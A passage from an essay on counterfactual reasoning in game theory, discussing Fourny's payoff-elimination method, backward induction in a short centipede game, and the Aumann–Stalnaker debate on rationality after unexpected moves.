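The second step keeps Ann rational by supposing that Bob cooperates, as we kept the woman at the window rational by supposing a net. On Lewis's ordering, if Bob in fact defects, he also defects in the nearest world where Ann cooperates, and she gets nothing. The third step is easier to accept if Bob can tell what Ann is doing, because he would have a good reason of his own to defect.

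Since the argument doesn't use symmetry, Fourny can apply it to other games. In the following example, Ann chooses D, E or F, and Bob chooses A, B or C.

| | Bob: A | Bob: B | Bob: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: D | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Ann: E | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Ann: F | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

F is best for Ann whatever Bob does, and C is Bob's best reply to F. This gives Ann 5 and Bob 6, which is the only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome where neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. Fourny's method starts with the least each player can guarantee, which is 5 for Ann if she chooses F and 3 for Bob if he chooses C. It rules out every outcome that gives either player less, leaving (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). Among these, D guarantees Ann 6 and A guarantees Bob 8, so the next round leaves only (6, 8). Both players do better than in the Nash equilibrium, although Ann could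 get 7 if she alone switched to F.

Fourny proves that if no player is ever indifferent between two outcomes, his method leaves at most one outcome, and no other outcome is better for both players than that one. In some games it leaves none. His players maximise what they would get, as players in ordinary game theory do, and he says they count as rational in a different sense only because different counterfactuals are true of them. So he keeps the same norm and changes what would happen if someone chose differently.

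If Ann defects alone, she still gets 3, and Fourny can say only that his assumptions were false of her. He thinks it is enough for the players to believe the assumptions, and suggests that honest people may behave this way because they think others can read them. But then the case for cooperating depends on whether they have good reason to think this. A player who thought others could not read her would have no reason to follow Fourny's reasoning.

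### Reasoning from the last move

When players move in turn, they can see what the others have done. Suppose Ann and Bob play a game with at most three moves.

| Who moves | If the player stops, Ann and Bob get | If the player passes |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1: Ann | 1, 0 | Bob moves |
| Move 2: Bob | 0, 2 | Ann moves again |
| Move 3: Ann | 3, 1 | They get 2, 4 |

The standard method of solving such games, backward induction, starts at the end.

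1. At move 3, Ann gets 3 by stopping and 2 by passing, so she would stop.
2. At move 2, Bob gets 2 by stopping. If he passed, Ann would stop and he would get 1, so he would stop.
3. At move 1, Ann gets 1 by stopping. If she passed, Bob would stop and she would get nothing, so she stops.

Ann therefore gets 1 and Bob gets nothing, although both would be better off if the game reached move 3, whatever Ann did there. She can't decide at the start what she will do at move 3. Bonanno agrees with several earlier writers that we can decide only what to do now, and can at best predict our later choices, much as we predict other people's. Ann and Bob may both be certain that she would stop at move 3, but they are only predicting her choice.

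The first two steps describe what would happen if Ann passed at move 1, but the third step implies that passing would be irrational, so it is unclear why Bob should still treat her as rational after she passes. The economist Ken Binmore raised this objection in 1987 and claimed that rational players would not necessarily stick to backward induction once someone had departed from it. *Backward induction in games* (2000) reports that critics have since called the assumptions behind the method implausible, or even incoherent.

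### What Bob should make of a pass

Let q be Bob's credence that Ann would pass at move 3. If he stops, he gets 2. If he passes, he can expect 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q. So he should pass if q is greater than 1/3, and what he should do depends on how he explains her first pass.

| Why Ann passed at move 1 | What Bob should expect at move 3 | What Bob should do |
|---|---|---|
| Her hand slipped | She will stop | Stop |
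| She thought Bob would pass | She will stop | Stop |
| She tends to pass even when it costs her | She will probably pass | Pass |

Ann could have been rational to pass if she thought Bob would pass. Passing at move 1 and stopping at move 3 gets her 3 if Bob passes and nothing if he stops, so it is worth more than 1 to her if she thinks he is more than 1/3 likely to pass. On this explanation, "if Ann passed" is a revised antecedent, because she has different beliefs that make passing rational. Bob should then stop, because Ann is still rational and would stop at move 3.

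Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975 that we treat every departure from rational play as a slip. On this view, players have a very small chance at each move of doing something they didn't intend, and slips at different moves are independent. So no matter how surprising Ann's first pass was, Bob should think she is very unlikely to slip again, and he should stop. Lewis's account of small miracles treats an irrational act in much the same way.

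But Bob can't conclude from a theory of counterfactuals alone that he has just seen a slip. Suppose one person in 100 always passes, and everyone else means to stop but slips one time in 1,000. In a group of 100,000, the 1,000 habitual passers will pass, and so will about 99 of the others. When Bob sees someone pass, he should be about 91% confident that she is a habitual passer, so he should pass too. If instead one person in 1,000 always passes and the others slip one time in 100, the chance that she will pass again is only about 10%, so he should stop.

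The first group also gives rational players a reason to pass. If Ann passes, Bob will take her for a habitual passer and pass too, and she can then stop and collect 3. But this works only if rational players pass less than about 2% of the time. Above that, Bob should be less than 1/3 confident that someone who passes is a habitual passer, so he should stop, and a rational player who passes gets nothing.

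### Supposing a pass and seeing one

Suppose Ann in fact stops at move 1, and we ask what would have happened if she had passed. On Lewis's account, the nearest world where she passes contains a small miracle in her brain just before move 1. Her reasons are otherwise unchanged, so she would still stop at move 3 if she got the chance. But Bob has just seen her pass and has no evidence that a miracle caused it, so he will pass at move 2 if he takes her move as a sign of lasting irrationality.

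When Ann decides what to do at move 1, then, she should not assume that Bob would know she was still rational if she passed. Passing would influence what he believes about her, and CDT requires her to take this into account. "If I passed" can still be a plain antecedent, which leaves her own grounds unchanged, because the change in Bob's opinion is an effect of her act and not part of what she supposes.

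Bonanno's distinction therefore matters more here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It may be objectively true that if Ann passed at move 1, she would stop at move 3, while Bob, who revises his beliefs when he sees her pass, concludes that she will pass again. Bonanno points out that the two approaches are much the same when players choose simultaneously but can differ when they move in turn, and that relying on objective counterfactuals may then be too restrictive. The general problem is how to assess what people would do after someone has done something unexpected. In *Choice-Driven Counterfactuals*, Canavotto and Pacuit (2022) study counterfactuals about how people would choose, including how to evaluate them after what they call a deviant action. One of the accounts they consider is inspired by Lewis.

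### Aumann's theorem and Stalnaker's objection

Robert Aumann gave the best-known defence of backward induction. He proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, play will follow backward induction. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Aumann treats a player's strategy as a full plan of what she would do at each of her moves, including moves that the game never reaches. A player is rational at a move if she does not know of another strategy that would have given her more from that point on. What Aumann called "substantive rationality" requires her to be rational at all of her moves, even those she knows the game will never reach. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) sets out the proof,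 which works backwards from the end of the game. In our game, Ann is rational at move 3, so she plans to stop there. Bob knows this, so he plans to stop at move 2. Ann knows his plan, so she stops at move 1. A longer game takes more of these steps, and the players know enough for all of them if everyone's rationality is common knowledge.

Robert Stalnaker objected that this kind of rationality involves reasoning about moves that the players know they will never make. He constructed a model in which the players' rationality is common knowledge but they do not follow backward induction. Halpern argues in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* that the two results do not really conflict, because Aumann and Stalnaker interpret "if the player were to reach this move, she would be rational there" differently.

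Suppose again that Ann stops at move 1, and we ask whether Bob's plan for move 2 is rational. Aumann judges it by what Bob knows in the actual situation, where Ann plans to stop at move 3. Stalnaker judges it by what Bob knows in the nearest situation where the game reaches move 2. In that situation Ann has passed at move 1, and she may also have a different plan for move 3. If Bob knows there that she will pass again, it is rational for him to pass. Halpern represents the difference with a function that takes the actual situation and a move, and returns the nearest situation where the game reaches that move. This function serves the same purpose as the selection function in Stalnaker's theory of conditionals.

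Aumann's reading comes closer to treating the pass as an isolated slip, since it leaves Ann's later plan unchanged. But it also keeps Bob's knowledge as it was at the start of the game, which Lewis's account doesn't allow, because in the nearest world where Ann passes, Bob sees her do it. Stalnaker's reading lets Bob learn from what he sees, but then we have to say which situation is nearest, and so whether Ann is still rational in it. Which reading of "if Ann passed" is right depends on what we want to know about Bob.

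### Avoiding the question

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, thought he could avoid this dispute for games like ours. He discusses the objection that if Ann passed, the players' rationality would no longer be common knowledge, which would undermine the argument for her stopping. He thinks the objection is unsound, but he also gives a proof that assumes only that, at the start of the game, it is common knowledge that the players will choose rationally at the moves they actually reach. The proof doesn't refer to what rational players would do at moves they never reach. It applies to the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or pass. Our game is a short version of it with the payoffs in the same order.

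Aumann asks which move is the last that the game could reach if his assumption holds, rather than what would happen after a pass. It can't be move 3, because Ann would stop there and Bob would know this at move 2, so he would have done better to stop then. It can't be move 2 either, because Ann would know at move 1 that Bob was going to stop, and would have done better to stop first. So the game ends at move 1.

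The assumption has to be about what players know when they move, not just what they know at the start. Aumann shows this with an example in which the players could be in any of the following situations.

| | Ann's plan | Bob's plan | With our payoffs, they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Pass at move 1, stop at move 3 | Pass | 3, 1 |
| Case 2 | Stop at move 1, but pass at move 3 if she got there | Pass | 1, 0 |
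| Case 3 | Stop at move 1, but pass at move 3 if she got there | Stop | 1, 0 |

At the start, Ann and Bob each know their own plan, but neither knows the other's unless it follows from this. Suppose they are in case 1. Bob can't yet tell whether they are in case 1 or case 2. In case 2, passing would be the better plan for him if his turn came, so he doesn't know that he would do better to stop. If we judge him by what he knows at the start, it is rational for him to pass. But when his turn comes, he has seen Ann pass, so he knows that they are in case 1 and that she will stop next. It would then be irrational for him to pass. Before the game, Bob could only suppose that Ann passed, and it made sense to consider what she would do in case 2, but that case is irrelevant once he has seen her pass.

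Aumann proved that Ann will stop at move 1 if his assumption holds. His proof doesn't cover what Bob should do if she passes, because the assumption would then be false. This is a limitation if we want to advise Bob, or to explain to Ann why she would lose by passing.

In *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, Balkenborg and Winter found that backward induction requires less than common knowledge of rationality. In the setting they consider, each player has to know that the others are rational at later moves, but not at earlier ones. So Bob can think that Ann was irrational to pass and still have reason to stop, as long as he knows that she will be rational at move 3. This answers the charge that backward induction is incoherent, but it doesn't show that Bob, after seeing Ann act irrationally, would still know that she will be rational later.

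### When beliefs can be mistaken

Aumann's theorems are about knowledge, and nobody can know something false. If the players only believe that everyone is rational, they may be wrong about each other's choices, and then backward induction can fail even though everyone is rational. Clausing (2004) uses a formal system that judges players by the beliefs they have when they come to move, and concludes that they need not follow backward induction even if they all start with a true common belief that everyone is rational. To derive backward induction, Clausing has to add a condition on the players' revised beliefs.

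In one example from our game, Bob is sure at the start that Ann will stop at once, because he thinks she expects him to stop at move 2. If she passed, though, he would conclude that she is a habitual passer, and he would pass too. Ann knows this about him, so she passes, he passes, and she stops at move 3 and gets 3. Ann is rational because she correctly predicts what Bob will do, and Bob is rational given what he believes at his turn. At the start, they both correctly believe that everyone is rational, that everyone believes this, and so on. Bob's mistakes are about what Ann expects him to do, whether she will stop at once, and, after she passes, why she did.

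If Bob had been disposed to treat a pass as a slip, he would have stopped at move 2. Ann would then have got nothing by passing, so she would have stopped at once. Even so, Bob could have started the game with the same beliefs about Ann, the same desires and the same options. Stalnaker (1998) makes the general point in *Belief revision in games* that whether a choice in a game is rational depends on how the players would revise their beliefs if something surprised them, as well as on what they believe. So an agent's grounds can settle which of her plans are rational only if they include how she would change her mind, just as the firefighter's grounds had to include what she remembered of her calculations.
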